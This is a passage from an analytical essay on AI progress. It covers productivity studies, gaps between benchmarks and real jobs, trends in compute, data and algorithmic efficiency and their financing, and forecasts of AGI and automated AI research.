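METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), uses a design that avoids both problems. Participants each had eight hours of their own working time to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times from a model only a few months newer. The result is striking, but it comes from a single task whose outcome a computer can easily measure.

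*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed the ordinary work of 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes weren't junk, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers ordered to produce more pull requests can also split their work into smaller ones.

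According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

### Where the gain goes

Typing code is less than half of the work between an idea and a release. Suppose coding is 36% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of its former time, which allows 30% more releases. The 36% is an invented figure, chosen to match the result. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more.

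Limited review time can reduce the gain from writing code faster with AI. If a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 24, no queue forms. If AI doubles the number written to 40, the queue grows by 16 every week until the team writes less, reviews less carefully or lets an AI do some of the reviewing. Integration also takes time, because two changes that each work alone can break the product when combined, and somebody has to find out why.

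A forecaster should distinguish these delays from a lack of demand. Better models could take over reviewing and integration, and the number of releases might then jump suddenly. But users have limited time to try new apps. A model could be as good as the best programmer alive without total downloads rising, so flat downloads are much better evidence about the economy than about the model's ability.

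In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A fix can pass every test and still be hard to read, or break something the tests don't cover. If a model's fixes pass the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers reject half of those fixes, the model produces usable work on only 40% of tasks.

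That overstates the problem somewhat. The fixes came from agents from 2024 and 2025, which couldn't respond to review comments as a human contributor could. A fix that needs ten more minutes of work also counts as rejected, even though it may still save someone an afternoon.

Figures from inside the AI companies suggest a wider gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on jobs from its staff than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the real jobs their models can finish 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates in the style of METR's graph for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

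The ratios are unreliable. Naam is an author and investor who argues against fast forecasts, and the benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. The tasks that staff hand over are also not a random sample of their work.

How the gap between benchmark tasks and real jobs changes over time matters more than its size. METR defended its graph by arguing that a constant error does not change the doubling time, but Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If that is right, models perform worse on real jobs than on benchmarks and are also improving more slowly on them. Another possible reason for the widening gap is that people give better models harder jobs of the same length. Sorting the jobs by difficulty as well as length would help to tell these explanations apart.

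### Judging what is worth doing

Someone can assess all the work discussed so far within minutes or days. It can take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and models get very little practice with feedback that slow.

METR added some tasks of this sort to its November suite. In one, a model had to design a new test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. The standard is demanding because a test that looks sensible can still be worthless, for example if models can pass it by a shortcut the designer didn't foresee. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

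A year earlier, every model's test designs had been "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5's were "borderline above the bar". (The bar is presumably lower than what METR would actually use.) Faisal notes that the suite has too few judgement tasks to extrapolate a trend. But METR (2026) found the same pattern elsewhere when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software problems that no public model METR had tried could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information.

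*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one narrow part of research judgement. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang tried three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, and the differences between models may be due to chance too. The gap between 60% and the human score of 77% is too big to be due to luck, if the human estimate is sound. Still, 77% is not very high either. Experts often disagree about which research is promising, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right.

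*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts in its use of computation for experiments. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

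Despite their similar names, *TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different skills. In *TasteVal*, the problem is already chosen and every experiment returns a result, so a model that starts with a bad guess can see that and try something else. *TASTE* is closer to deciding what is worth working on. The model reads two descriptions and must commit to an answer without running any experiments, and the correct answer is an opinion.

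*TasteVal* also counts only the computation spent on experiments, so it doesn't penalise long reasoning between them. ARC-AGI-3's scoring didn't penalise long reasoning either. Counting this way is reasonable for AI research, where experiments are often the expensive part, but it favours models over people because models can read and weigh more between experiments.

The most likely interpretation is that the best models are now very good at pursuing a research question but much worse at choosing one, though the evidence for the first claim is stronger. A fairer test of choosing questions would show models and experts past proposals with the results hidden and ask them to predict which ones succeeded. The proposals would have to be recent, because the results of older ones might be in the models' training data.

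### How much of AGI do these tests cover?

The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI can match capable humans in one large area of work. Fable 5.2's score shows that models can't yet do so but are no longer far off on many kinds of project. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes tutoring and other jobs that require talking to the client; project management and other teamwork; and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues say that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

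The studies of programmers measure how much people accomplish with AI. A tool can triple someone's output without being able to do the job alone. These studies are useful for predicting AI's effect on the economy, but they would be a poor test of whether a system meets the definition of AGI.

Only a handful of tests measure judgement about distant results, and all of them are about research. None covers a manager deciding whom to hire or a doctor deciding when to stop treatment. The tests also leave out negotiation, persuasion, and looking after one project for a year while its goals change. None of them measures whether an agent gets better at a job by doing it, which is much of what an employer pays an experienced person for. Each of the 240 freelance projects starts from a fresh brief, so an agent carries nothing it learns from one project to the next.

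## The compute, data and algorithms behind the trends

Models improve because companies train them with more compute, better data and better methods. Trends in capability over time, such as those in time horizons or the ECI, will therefore continue only if these inputs keep growing, or if some grow fast enough to make up for slower growth in the others.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the inputs into one number by asking how much compute last year's data and methods would have needed to match this year's model. Suppose a company uses four times as much training compute as last year. It also picks its training text so much better that a model needs only half the compute to reach a given score, and improves the network's design so that it needs a third less again. The gains multiply:

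4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12

The company's effective compute has grown 12-fold in a year. At that rate, it grows 1,728-fold in three years, of which compute itself accounts for a factor of only 64.

The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers both the factor of 2 and the factor of 1.5, although the gain from better text is not algorithmic. The amount of text is a separate problem, because under the Chinchilla formula a company with four times the compute needs about twice as many tokens, however good they are.

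Multiplying the gains from compute, data and algorithms assumes that they are independent. If better methods improve only larger models, the gains are not independent, and slower growth in compute would slow the other gains too.

### How fast is compute growing?

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Training compute for frontier language models alone has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

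The record for training compute has grown more slowly of late. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and GPT-6 Astra used about 47 times as much three and a half years later, which is threefold growth a year. At 4.3-fold growth a year, it would have used about 165 times as much. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and about half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. But slower growth is consistent with OpenAI training GPT-5 in 2025 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

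Companies get more training compute from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. A company that trains for longer keeps using older methods while its rivals start new runs with better ones. If nothing replaced the contribution from longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold.

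The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Factories have struggled to make enough of the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and to package the two together. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites an estimate by market researcher IDC that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity.

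The chips also need buildings and electricity. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten, according to its *AI data centers*. This is presumably because chips now do more computation per watt. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies have to decide now which data centres they will use for training in 2028 and 2029.

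### Can the growth last until 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
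| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays as signals pass through a larger network | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Such a run would use about 210 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. To reach that scale by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest training run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year.

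Epoch estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta trained that model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts. The larger run uses 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads out the demand. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so the country generates enough electricity. Getting 6 gigawatts to one company's chips would be harder, since even a large aluminium smelter uses only about one.

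Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year while the world's tripled, so part of its growth came from taking a larger share. If two companies started with 20% and their compute kept quadrupling while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

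Keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to grow about 2.7-fold a year, since a dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

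### Who lends the money?

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and came to almost $10 billion, including infrastructure, between July and September 2026.

Much of the money is borrowed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which is unguaranteed and repaid last, pays 8.5%.

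Epoch concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information has reported that capital is now the main bottleneck, in an article introducing a panel of executives from companies that sell computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, and McKinsey projects demand for 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. Both views could be right if lenders will fund the computing power needed for 2027 but not the amount needed for 2030.

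AI shares then fell sharply. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). Yet on November 19 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the largest share offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Investors had become more nervous but were still willing to pay for the leading companies' growth.

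A longer fall would be more serious because the guarantors, Broadcom and Google, also depend on demand for AI, so bad news could weaken them and the borrower at once. Even then, the effect on models would not be immediate, since companies would probably finish most of the sites they had already started. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for departing from the trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

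### How much text is left?

At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would use about 56 trillion tokens, if all the compute went into pretraining. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 820 trillion.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and for how many times models can usefully train on it. Epoch AI reports a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median year of 2028, when a training run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

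This date has already moved once, as the same group expected in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) explains that developers had since found ways to get more out of their data, including training on the same sources several times. The date may be moving again because compute has grown more slowly than expected. GPT-6 Astra used about a fiftieth of the compute in the median forecast. The compute record will reach the forecast level in 2029 if it grows 4.3-fold a year, or in 2030 if it grows threefold a year.

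But companies often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the ratio at up to 100 times that. For a fixed amount of compute, 100 times as many tokens per parameter means ten times as many tokens and a tenth of the parameters. A run with GPT-6 Astra's compute would then need 560 trillion tokens, well above the central estimate of the stock. So some companies may already have reached the limit and be filling the gap with other data.

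### Can other data replace it?

Epoch's 2024 analysis suggested that images, video and sound could triple the number of tokens available for training, but in the experiments on mixed training, such data improved text prediction only slightly or made it worse. Repeated text also loses value with each pass. A company that filters its text strictly ends up with a small collection and has to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that a larger, less strictly filtered collection works better in that case.

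Synthetic data, which is text that models write, has the most room to grow. One common use is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Anson Ho of Epoch AI. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation alone doesn't help a company build a model better than its best existing one.

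To get more out of synthetic data, a company needs a way to tell good output from bad. As in reinforcement learning, a program can check maths and code but not most other work, so synthetic data is likely to ease the data shortage most where models are already strongest. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, and say they have no active reason to think its gains are limited. Leading companies use it widely but publish little about how far it can extend a fixed stock of human text.

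### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simpler of the two ways Ho describes to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score, find the models that reached it over the years, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. Few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable score, which can make the estimates unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

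The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once that predicts performance from compute and the date. This uses more data, but Ho's version assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the model can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

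Central estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess for all training is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This range is wide enough to fit nearly every position in the debate about AGI. Three years of research would be equivalent to 8 times as much compute at 2-fold a year and 125,000 times as much at 50-fold.

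### Data or methods?

Patel and Han avoided the problem of missing records by training the models themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public text dataset. They trained models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare losses in the usual way because the training texts differed.

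Over six years, better training text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. The early text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The later collections come from much larger crawls of the web, and some use a trained classifier to pick the most useful pages.

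This is far below Ho's 10-fold a year, which would give a factor of a million over six years. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which explains some of the gap. They also used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's compute. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from careful selection, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. The recipes also probably help more than the test shows, because much of the research on network design has gone into preventing failures in huge training runs, and those failures would rarely occur in models this small.

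### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with a transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7. In a direct test, the combination reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

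The rest seems to depend on size. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some small amount of compute, but when the new method gets k times as much, the old one needs k^1.2 times as much to match it. The new method's advantage is then a factor of k^0.2, which grows with k.

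| Increase in compute | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|
| 1 (starting point) | 1 |
| 100 times | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 times | 6.3 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 16 times |

No new method appears between these rows. A company that adopts the method once will appear to make steady algorithmic progress, but only while it keeps buying chips.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their own curves to 2023's compute and estimate a total reduction in compute of 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and correcting Kaplan's split between parameters and text contributes 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements combined might reduce compute by only a factor of 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

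Whether there is any measured progress at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

The conclusion is a very long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to models that used about 100,000 times as much. Scale also can't explain all progress, because models improved a lot in 2025 while training compute hardly grew. Ho thinks better data is a more natural explanation for that year's improvement.

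In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect is small for current progress, because companies probably compare each model with what last year's methods would have achieved, and compute grows only a few-fold in a year. In his invented example, new methods save a factor of 3.3 at this year's compute and 2.5 at last year's. The correction is modest for one year but grows to a factor of 2.4 over three. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures.

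Compute also limits the search for new methods. An idea that works only in large models will look useless in a small experiment, and researchers at OpenAI have found many ideas that look good in small models but fail in large ones. A company with little compute to spare would have trouble telling which ideas work in large models.

### Falling prices are a different trend

The price of a given level of performance has been falling faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

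The price of running a model, as distinct from the compute needed to train it, can fall because chips get cheaper, because software runs the same model more efficiently, or because a company distils a large model into a small one. Competition also lowers prices. Just after a model first reaches a given score, when its maker can briefly charge a premium, prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year and attributes only about a factor of 3 to more efficient algorithms.

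Lower prices let more people use the abilities models had last year. They also let a company run more agents or longer reasoning for the same money, which can improve results on hard problems. But adding the 13-fold price drop to estimates of effective compute would count some improvements twice and include price cuts unrelated to what models can do. The benchmark price also leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of having a person check the work, which may be most of the cost of a real job.

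### If compute growth slowed

If the world spent the same amount on AI chips every year from 2027, and the leading companies could not increase their share, their compute would still grow for a while. If the world's stock of compute had just tripled in a year, two-thirds of it would be new. Spending the same amount again, with compute per dollar improving by 49% a year, would double the stock in the first year, then increase it 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the next two, ignoring chips that wear out. The total increase over three years would be 5.7-fold, compared with 80-fold at the historical growth rate for training runs.

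The table shows how this could change effective compute and time horizons. Its baseline is threefold algorithmic progress a year and a horizon that doubles every four months, on the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute. In the last row, algorithmic progress falls to twofold a year because some of it depends on scale.

| Over three years | Compute | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Time horizon |
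|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4.3-fold a year | 80 times | 27 times | 2,100 times | 500 times, doubling every 4 months |
| Flat spending, research unaffected | 5.7 times | 27 times | 150 times | 60 times, doubling every 6 months |
| Flat spending, research slows too | 5.7 times | 8 times | 45 times | 22 times, doubling every 8 months |

The inputs are too uncertain for this to be a forecast, but for most reasonable values, progress slows without stopping, and a one-week horizon still grows to many months. The trend would look more like the slower one METR first reported in 2025 than like a plateau. The slowdown would be even milder if algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year and most of it doesn't depend on scale.

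GPT-5 is the closest thing to a real example of a slowdown in compute. Its training compute was cut, but capabilities kept rising because reinforcement learning still took little compute to scale up. Capabilities would rise as well through a second slowdown only if researchers had another neglected method to turn to.

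## Forecasts of AGI built on the trends

To turn a capability trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster needs a starting point, a growth rate and a threshold. METR's time horizons provide the first two, though there is some disagreement about the rate. The threshold is a guess, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must complete to count as AGI.

### From a trend to a date

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. If the threshold is a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 13.9-fold, which takes 3.8 doublings. At METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach the threshold in about 14 months, in spring 2027. At METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 27 months, until spring 2028.

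Those dates are for an agent that succeeds half the time. METR put the same model's 80% horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes, so a forecaster who wants more reliability has to start from a much shorter horizon. The table uses the same assumed doubling time for every success rate.

| Task length | Success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
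| 1 working month | 50% | 3.8 | 14 months (2027) | 27 months (2028) |
| 1 working year | 50% | 7.4 | 27 months (2028) | 52 months (2030) |
| 3 working years | 50% | 9.0 | 32 months (2028) | 63 months (2031) |
| 1 working month | 80% | 7.2 | 26 months (2028) | 50 months (2030) |
| 1 working year | 80% | 10.7 | 39 months (2029) | 75 months (2032) |
| 1 working month | 98% | 13.2 | 48 months (2030) | 93 months (2033) |

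Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% delays the date about as much as raising the required horizon from a month to a year. Requiring 98% delays it far more than any other change in the table, but that row is very rough. It extends the S-curve through Opus 4.6's other two horizons, which gives a 98% horizon of about one minute. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so the doubling time matters most for distant targets. The starting point hardly matters. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was eight hours, the first date moves by two months.

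The best horizon should have reached about 46 hours by September 2026 at the faster rate, or 24 hours at the slower rate. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about a working week. This favours the faster rate, but METR presumably used the same model to estimate that rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

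These forecasts apply to benchmark tasks in software. If horizons on real jobs are 33 to 41 times shorter, as Naam estimates, reaching a given horizon on those jobs would take about five more doublings, or a year and a half longer at the faster rate and three years longer at the slower one. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay if it continues.

### Biological anchors

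In 2020, before anyone measured time horizons, Ajeya Cotra took the finish line from the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the method, which has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
2. Estimate how much training compute a neural network would need, with 2020 methods, to do as much.
3. Reduce that figure each year to allow for better methods.
4. Estimate how much training compute people will be able to afford each year, and find the year when it is enough.

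Cotra's median was 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the premises were impressively correct but the date about twenty years too late. (That judgement relies on newer forecasts, since nobody has built such a system yet.)

The third step seems to have caused much of the error. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, which is about a 1.3-fold reduction a year. Patel and Han's low estimate is 1.9-fold a year, and Ho's best guess is tenfold.

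To see how much this matters, take an invented requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. GPT-3 used about 10^23, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^12. Here are the results if training compute grows 4.3-fold every year:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year it reaches the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| 3-fold | 13-fold | 2031 |
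| 10-fold | 43-fold | 2027 |

Cotra used wide ranges rather than single values, so these aren't her dates. But a forecaster who predicted the growth of compute exactly could still be wrong about the date by nine years.

The brain comparison is the weakest assumption. Nobody knows whether a network needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, and the comparison doesn't indicate which abilities will come first. A model can already do original mathematics while failing at most freelance projects, and a single threshold can't represent such uneven abilities.

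### The AI Futures Model

The forecasting group behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, uses METR's trend instead of the brain. The inputs to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) are the time horizon trend, projections of the leading company's computing power and staff, and guesses about how much each contributes to research. The model has three stages:

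1. AI automates coding. An "automated coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and learning from experiments. A "superhuman AI researcher" has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all the human ones unnecessary.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it becomes superintelligent within months, and in others progress fizzles out until the company gets more computing power.

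With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its designers, the model predicted a superhuman coder in about 2032. The group's previous model had predicted 2027 or 2028. The later date came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

The horizon an automated coder needs is largely a guess, and so is the shape of the trend. The group reasons that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. It therefore prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. With ordinary exponential growth instead, the automated coder forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the designers, arrives five years later, in 2034.

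*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. If the horizon grows exponentially from Opus 4.6's 80% level, the first change brings the date forward by about 18 months and the second by about six. He based the second change on how impressive he found Opus 4.6, not on a measurement of what an automated coder needs.

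By August the group had become less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but relies on scarce and unreliable data.

As a cruder check, the group also extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year reaches $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found an annualised growth rate of eightfold in early 2026, which would bring that date forward by about two years. But part of the increase came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. This shift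 can raise the average growth rate without any company growing faster.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to the shape of the horizon trend. Changing that one setting could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets out his alternative, which has two equations and doesn't use time horizons:

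S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(C × S) − ln E)))

S is the efficiency of AI methods, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. C × S is effective compute. AI can do half of the tasks when effective compute reaches E, and v sets how quickly AI takes over the rest.

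In this model, people work only on tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each researcher gets twice as much done, and if AI does 90%, ten times as much. To be cautious, Kwa assumes AI never does all of the tasks.

He assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that methods were improving fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. In the median simulation, AI can do over 99% of AI research in 2032.

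The most fragile part of the forecast is the link between capability and automation. Across Kwa's range for v, automating 73% of tasks instead of 50% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), going from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 to 7.5 years, before counting any acceleration.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and describes the settings as educated guesses. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems overconfident, because agreement between models is weak evidence when they rely on the same trends and many of the same guesses.

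### AI that does AI research

In both of these models, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which makes the trend steeper. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best outside evidence on whether this is happening. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

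METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

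METR disclosed redactions, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The doubling is therefore reasonably well supported for tasks with clear answers, but the 80% is a judgement that outsiders have to take on trust.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Both can be true if Claude leads many of the smaller projects.

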